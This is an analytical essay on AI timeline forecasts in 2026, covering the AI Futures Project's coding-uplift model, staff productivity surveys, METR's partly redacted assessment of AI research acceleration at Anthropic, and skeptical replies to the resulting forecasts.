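By August the AI Futures Project's forecasters, Kokotajlo and Lifland, now joined by Brendan Halstead, gave the most weight to coding uplift instead of time horizons. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They still used time horizons, along with company revenue. Their main complaint about time horizons was that they were unsure how long a horizon AC requires, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

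The simplest version of their new model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting 1 leaves the part that AI adds. If U is uplift now, A is the uplift at which AC arrives and D is the doubling time in months, then:

months until AC = D × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, an uplift of 20x for AC, and a doubling time of 5 months. The doubling time applies to the part of the uplift that AI adds, which must grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts AC in the spring of 2028. Someone who took Anthropic's survey at face value would start from 4x and use a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The added part would then have to grow only from 3 to 19, which would take about 10 months.

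The first two of Kokotajlo's inputs depend heavily on impressions. He chose 2x after considering METR's second developer trial, which he took as a lower bound, along with Anthropic's 4x and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for AI research labor as a whole. He chose 5 months partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, whose impression was that uplift was growing more slowly than the surveys implied. Staff impressions supplied much of the data by August, whereas in April one impression had adjusted a benchmark forecast.

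Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the forecasters chose the inputs for all three methods themselves and acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his inputs for it.

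A reader of the AI Futures Project update raised a more basic objection, that speeding up programmers doesn't show that AI can work without them. Suppose AI does 95% of the coding instantly and people must do the rest. Uplift would be 20x, yet AI alone would produce nothing usable, and no company would choose to lose its engineers. The reply was that AI is gradually taking over coding and will eventually do all of it, so uplift is a fair proxy for how close AI is to that point. That may be true of most coding, but the model would give too early a date if the last few percent are unusually hard.

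### Whether a constant exaggeration cancels out

Kokotajlo accepted that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argued that this would not affect the growth rate unless the exaggeration had also been growing. Halving the growth rate would double the whole wait for AC, while halving today's value of uplift minus 1 would delay AC by only one doubling, or 5 months with his inputs.

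The growth rate comes from two Anthropic surveys. Staff reported a median uplift of 1.25x for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and about 4x for Mythos Preview seven months later. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the forecasters instead used the date when a model that capable would have arrived if progress had stayed on trend. This lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months.

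The exaggeration cancels out exactly only if people always inflate the added part by the same factor. If they instead inflate the whole uplift by a constant factor of 1.2, the true figures were about 1.04x and 3.3x, and the added part grew 56-fold, which is faster than the surveys suggest and from a lower starting point.

The exaggeration seems more likely to have grown. As AI improves, people use it for more work they would never have done by hand. In June Anthropic described over 800 fixes by Claude that the responsible engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but nobody would have spent four years on them. People's memory of working without AI also fades, and one employee had not written any code themselves for about five months.

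The two surveys also had different respondents. Anthropic chose the Sonnet 4.5 respondents from the heaviest users of Claude Code, its coding agent, while the Mythos Preview poll covered 130 people across its research teams. Heavy users tend to report more uplift, so this difference alone would make the measured growth too slow. But the starting uplift was only 0.25 (a 1.25x speedup), and small changes to a number that low have a large effect on the growth rate. In a larger staff survey, run when Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were Anthropic's best models, employees reported a 50% productivity boost. Taken literally, uplift then fell from 1.5x to 1.25x with a better model, so differences in sample and wording were probably larger than the real change. If that survey is the starting point, and took place about a month before the Sonnet 4.5 one, the same trend correction gives a doubling time of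 a little over 5 months, which is close to the figure Kokotajlo reached by a different method.

METR's survey asked the same people about different years, which avoids the problem of changing samples. Their median estimate of value uplift was 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, which implies that the uplift above 1x doubles about every 6.9 months. But they estimated the earlier figure from memory, and most of them did not work at leading AI companies. They were also estimating the value of all their work, while the model's input is coding speed.

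| Uplift now | Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | Basis for the doubling time | Months until 20x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3.6 months | Anthropic's surveys | about 10 |
| 2x | 3.6 months | Anthropic's surveys | about 15 |
| 2x | 5 months | Kokotajlo's median | about 21 |
| 2x | 6.9 months | METR's survey | about 29 |

METR's respondents expected growth to slow. Their median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5x, and if uplift minus 1 kept growing at the pace this implies, it would take about seven more years to reach 20x. People often expect exponential growth to level off too soon, so this forecast is not a good reason to expect AC in the 2030s. But anyone who uses workers' reports of their present uplift to argue for short timelines should explain why the same workers' expectations deserve much less weight.

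## Autumn 2026: outside investigators examine Anthropic's speedup

The AI Futures Project's August forecast depended heavily on what staff at AI companies said about their own productivity. A more direct test is whether a company's models are improving faster than before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, is the first detailed attempt at such a test by outsiders with access to a company's private data.

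The team put in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data.

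*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models it was assessing. So the people who perhaps did the most to shorten others' timelines this autumn had no hands-on experience with those models. They worked from records and from conversations with people who had used them.

### What staff said and what METR measured

METR treated Anthropic's informal staff polls as very loose evidence of speedup, much as it had treated the company's earlier staff survey. In the polls, held on the office chat, employees used emoji to report how much faster the most capable internal model made them at their work. The average in October was about 12x.

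The interviews were more useful for explaining how AI might speed up research. Brinsa describes one researcher who said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of it came from AI, so even people who used the models every day and could see the company's results couldn't settle the question from experience.

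METR's main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's combined benchmark score. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. At the earlier pace, the past year's progress would have taken about two years.

The 95% interval for this figure, 1.5 to 2.8, is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. Changing that assumption gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

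When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would make its later progress look like a bigger change than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 is probably the less reliable figure.

The strongest reason to believe in a lasting acceleration comes from unreleased models, which METR dated from the day most Anthropic employees could use them. These models make it harder to argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress otherwise kept its old pace, which one could still argue from the publicly known models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models rule that out (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which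 AI builds better AI). Nobody outside the company could have seen this evidence by using its products.

| Finding | METR's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's AECI scores relative to the earlier rate | 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) | Measured |
| The same under other assumptions | 1.1x to 2.9x | Measured |
| The same with all developers' models | 1.4x | Measured |
| Overall pace of improvement on well-specified tasks | About 2x; 1.3x or 3x would not surprise METR | Judgment, partly from redacted evidence |
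| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80% | Guess |

Most, but not all, of the METR team accepted the overall judgment of about 2x. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI had since become the main cause. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life" in that direction.

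### Deferring to investigators whose evidence is secret

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR wrote that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

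METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it. Another team with the same evidence might have estimated a 1.5x speedup.

Still, METR is a better source on this question than an enthusiastic employee. The employee knows what working with the model is like, but would probably be enthusiastic whether AI had doubled the company's progress or raised it by a third. METR could compare scores before and after October 2025. It had also criticized Anthropic's evidence before, and according to Mowshowitz its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so its conclusion deserves more weight than if the team had believed it from the start.

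But METR's independence was limited. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and midway through the investigation it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR disclosed all this. None of it shows that the findings are biased, but it does mean that accepting the 80% figure is almost entirely a matter of trust, whereas an outsider can at least argue about the AECI figures.

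*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that people should not have needed METR, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months. This complaint is partly fair, but the insiders again disagreed with each other. Anthropic's staff polls suggested enormous speedups, while the company officially stated that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research.

### Where Anthropic and METR differed

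Anthropic made that official statement in its August risk report. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. It had become less confident of this because models were scoring too close to the top of its most concrete tests for the tests to measure further improvement.

The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2x, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above 2x "plausible". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the private report's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

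The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates, but Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

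Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra's conclusion is open to question because the policy uses the fastest earlier rate as its baseline, while METR compared recent progress with March 2024 to October 2025, which it acknowledged may have been an unusually slow period for Anthropic.

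Anthropic's public wording suggested less acceleration than its private report did, although people who distrust AI companies usually expect them to exaggerate. A company has reason to describe its progress as fast when it is seeking investors, but as slightly slower when it is near its own safety threshold. Outsiders would therefore not have reached the right answer by discounting everything insiders say by a fixed amount.

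### The November 10 forecast

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project revised its timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group called METR's assessment its biggest single source of evidence and estimated that AI was now speeding up Anthropic's progress by 1.7x. That is roughly METR's 1.9x with the gain above 1x reduced by 20%.

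In August, Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, implied less than a 4% chance of a 1.7x speedup from AI by November and even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029. An SAR is AI good enough that a company would prefer it alone to the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the forecasters now think an SAR will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

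| Method | When SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only the runs with a 1.7x speedup from AI in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent rate of progress in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending how much AI speeds up software research per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the levels of automation in Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
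| Extending staff's self-reported labor uplift | Mid-2028 |

Self-reported uplift gives the latest date in the table, mid-2028. The new forecast is earlier than that, so critics can't dismiss it as the excitement of AI company staff. Lifland and colleagues think the mid-2028 date could be too late, because this method leaves out the way automation speeds up further automation, or too early, because staff may exaggerate.

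The five methods in the table roughly agree, but several use the same recent rise in Anthropic's scores or the same 1.7x, so the dates from those methods would all move if METR's estimates were wrong. If the true acceleration were the 1.4x that METR found across all developers, and AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution would be about 1.3x. That is the top of the 1.15x to 1.3x range that, according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected for this year. With the original 1.9x and an AI share of one half, AI's contribution would be 1.45x.

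Someone who fully trusted the August model would also have changed their mind much less. Suppose METR would report a doubling with probability 0.6 if AI had really sped up progress by at least 1.7x, and 0.1 if it hadn't (both numbers are invented). The likelihood ratio is 6, which would raise the probability of such a speedup from 4% to 20%. A forecaster who ends up well above 20% must think the model was wrong.

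Lifland and colleagues do think so, but could not reach strong conclusions about why. This is a particular problem for the February 2027 date, which comes from keeping the August model's assumptions and throwing away the runs that don't match the new estimate. They said they had published quickly and might have made modeling errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions.

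### Skeptical replies

Some people who accept METR's findings still think the new forecast goes too far. Mowshowitz puts the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that people are treating full superintelligence that year as the default expectation. Patel, whose own use of the models had lengthened his timelines in 2025, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) makes the most detailed case against METR's findings, which he had largely endorsed in an earlier explainer. His main objection is that METR ruled out training compute as the cause but not experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas. He expects experiment compute to have grown faster than before, because a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more of it.

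According to Greenblatt's formula from earlier in the year, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend speeds up progress by about 1.24x even if researchers are no faster. Doubling progress would then require a serial labor acceleration of about 3x instead of 5.3x. METR may have evidence against this explanation, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so outsiders can't tell whether the objection has an answer.

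Cotra had argued that the required labor uplift is even higher, perhaps 10x. Like Greenblatt, she allows for training runs and experiment compute. She estimates that doubling progress requires better algorithms to arrive two to three times as fast. Because she gives labor and experiment compute equal weight, she squares this to get 4x to 9x. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further. She noticed that 10x was close to the 12x in the staff polls.

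That match is weak support, because her figure is very uncertain and she derived it by assuming that METR's doubling was real and due to AI. Tadepalli considers such uplifts implausible. He calculates that if AI made Anthropic's researchers 7 times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of them, or 91% of its experiment compute, to giving up frontier AI. He suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades. He also describes how easily someone could report a large uplift in good faith. With AI, he wrote his review of METR's findings in eight hours instead of perhaps a full week, a 5x speedup, but one burst of work is little evidence of how much AI speeds up the rest of his job.

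For a better estimate, he turns to a November survey in which OpenAI asked its researchers about similar trades. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. He calculates that this implies a serial labor acceleration of only about 1.3x, which would speed up overall progress by roughly 1.1x.

But GPT-5.2 came out after METR's baseline period ended, so the survey leaves out whatever researchers had already gained from it. If GPT-5.2 had made them 1.5 times as fast, the total would be about 2x, and Greenblatt's formula would give a 1.3x speedup in progress, still well below 1.7x. The survey is probably the best published evidence against the new forecast, although it comes from a different company.

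METR's findings may also apply only to Anthropic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers were coding faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress probably wouldn't speed up as much. Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind has recently caught up on public benchmarks, which is surprising if the companies with the best internal models are pulling away, though he grants that DeepMind may still be behind internally.

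His remaining objection is about what happens after SAR. People with long timelines often accept that AI may automate AI research, but expect progress elsewhere to wait for things like data from other fields. METR's assessment provides no evidence about whether it would have to wait. The assessment also measured progress on well-specified tasks, while an SAR would have to decide which research is worth doing.
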